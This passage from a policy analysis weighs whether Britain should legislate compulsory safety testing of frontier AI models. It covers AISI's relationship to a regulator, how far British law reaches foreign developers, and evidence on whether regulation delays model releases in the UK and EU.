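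Separating AISI from the regulator would not fully solve the problem. If AISI had to pass every result to the regulator, companies would treat it as the regulator's laboratory. If it passed on nothing, the regulator would need its own testers, who are scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute already considers AISI too disconnected from regulatory action. AISI could instead report only severe dangers, under criteria it had published in advance, and the regulator could demand access to a model only after a company had refused AISI, which would give companies another reason to cooperate voluntarily.

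The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* raised the possibility of giving ministers interim powers while safety standards were still immature. That would be quicker than setting up a new regulator, but the politicians enforcing rules against AI companies would also want those companies to invest in Britain.

### Whether Britain can compel foreign developers

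Reynolds's main objection is that a British law could cost the country access to the newest models. Constantin reported that he also thought having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. In his view, competition between the United States and China drives much of the AI race, and Britain cannot control it.

Reynolds argues that British law would be ineffective and that it would drive companies away, but these arguments are in tension. If American developers would withhold models to avoid the law, then it could affect them through their British customers. Their response would depend on whether access to those customers is worth the cost of compliance.

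Parliament already regulates foreign companies in this way. The Online Safety Act applies to platforms based abroad if they have enough links with Britain, such as a significant number of British users. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, therefore has a sound legal basis for saying that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. A law that applied to sales in Britain would fill some of the ten gaps much better than others:

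| What the committee wants | How well it would work on a foreign developer |
|---|---|
| Defined risks, access to models, outside checks and safety evidence | Well for models sold in Britain, because ministers could make them conditions of sale |
| Incident reports | Well for incidents in Britain; less well for incidents abroad that only the company knows about |
| Power to halt deployment | Could stop sales in Britain, but not use elsewhere |
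| Controls on training and internal deployment | Poorly, because most of this work happens abroad |
| Safeguards for irreversible releases | Poorly once anyone can download a model |
| Compensation | Courts could award it, but might struggle to collect it from a company with no British assets |
| Whistleblower protection | Well for staff in Britain; poorly for those in San Francisco |

A developer could meet a British duty to submit documents cheaply by reusing what it writes for the EU and California. A separate British test for every model would cost more. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company might refuse a British test even if it would accept the same test from the EU. British ministers could reduce that risk by accepting tests already done for another government, if AISI could see the results.

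Losing access to a new model even briefly could be dangerous, because British organisations' systems could be left exposed while attackers elsewhere used it. Smith points to a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, which researchers found in October using OpenAI's tools. According to Byrne, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A law could deal with this risk by letting hospitals, banks and security firms use a model while AISI was still testing it.

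Reynolds's case is more convincing if the threat comes from Washington. A company can weigh the cost of a British test against its revenue from British customers, but the US government might object for political reasons and has already shown that it can restrict AISI's access. Ministers could try to agree a testing scheme with American officials first. If that failed, they would have to decide whether a legal right to test models was worth the risk of losing some of them.

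### Whether safety rules delay new models

The Centre for the Governance of AI has measured how often companies release models later in Britain and the EU than in the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

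Companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain (about 26) and 11 per cent in the EU (about 41). Together, these roughly match the study's total of 68 cases if the researchers counted the two markets separately. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of language support.

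These numbers give little support to the claim that compulsory safety testing would delay models. The main regulatory cause of delays was data protection law, especially rules on using personal data for training. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) makes the same distinction. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until afterwards. The study therefore cannot show that safety rules don't cause delays either.

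Causes are also hard to establish from public sources. Companies have little reason to admit that a product was not ready, and those that dislike a law may be happy to blame it. The overall percentages depend heavily on Meta, which delayed or withheld about 15 per cent of its releases in Britain and 26 per cent in the EU. They also give minor and major models equal weight. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU had to wait once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could use the model through an API from the start.

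The difference between Britain and the EU is more informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers attributed the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If they are right, a British testing duty might cause little delay if it were clear and guidance came promptly, but a vague duty could cause a lot.

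Delays had also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain or the EU. But some models went only to selected partners, and the researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than European regulation. That supports Reynolds's worry about access, but it does not show that British safety rules would reduce access.

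A compulsory test would delay a release only if it finished after the company's own preparations. In the hypothetical release of March 2027, 46 days passed between the end of training and the launch. A test of 20 business days, the EU Code's recommended minimum, would fit within that period if it started promptly. If AISI lacked staff and started a month late, the British release would slip by about two weeks. Parliament could set a deadline for the testers as well as for the company, so that a staff shortage at AISI did not hold up a model.

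### Where developers, the public and ministers stand

Leading developers accept more regulation than they did in 2024, when Meta's Nick Clegg objected to burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, and some people in the industry have told Burnham that governments need to intervene. None of this amounts to support for compulsory testing in Britain. A company may support only those rules that it already follows and its competitors do not.

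The British public appears to favour regulation. In an August 2026 article, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie cites polls with support as high as 89 per cent and argues that a bill could appeal to both Reform UK and Green voters. But people who support regulation in general may not support a law that would make them wait for new models. To test Reynolds's argument, a poll would have to ask about that trade-off.

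Ritchie also argues that the case for regulating models themselves no longer depends on predictions. In 2024 the case relied on what AI might do one day, but by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws and the company's owners had decided who could use it. This answers the old objection that a law would be premature, though it leaves open what the law should require.

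The government has not permanently ruled out legislation. On 16 September, two days after the human rights committee's report, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". Ministers had until mid-November to answer the committee's report. They also normally reply to Commons committees within two months, so a formal answer to *Guardrails for growth* should come by mid-January 2027.

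Ministers want to agree common safeguards through the G20, but Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of acting in Britain before those talks finish. Byrne told Burnham that his four guardrails echoed many of the committee's principles. They include independent checks on developers, but Reynolds opposes making such checks a legal duty in Britain alone.

An international agreement would ease Reynolds's concern about acting alone, but Britain would still need its own law. Treaties bind governments, and in Britain they generally cannot impose duties on companies until Parliament legislates. If Burnham's compact requires developers to accept independent checks, Parliament will have to decide who does the checking, what they can see and what happens to a company that refuses.
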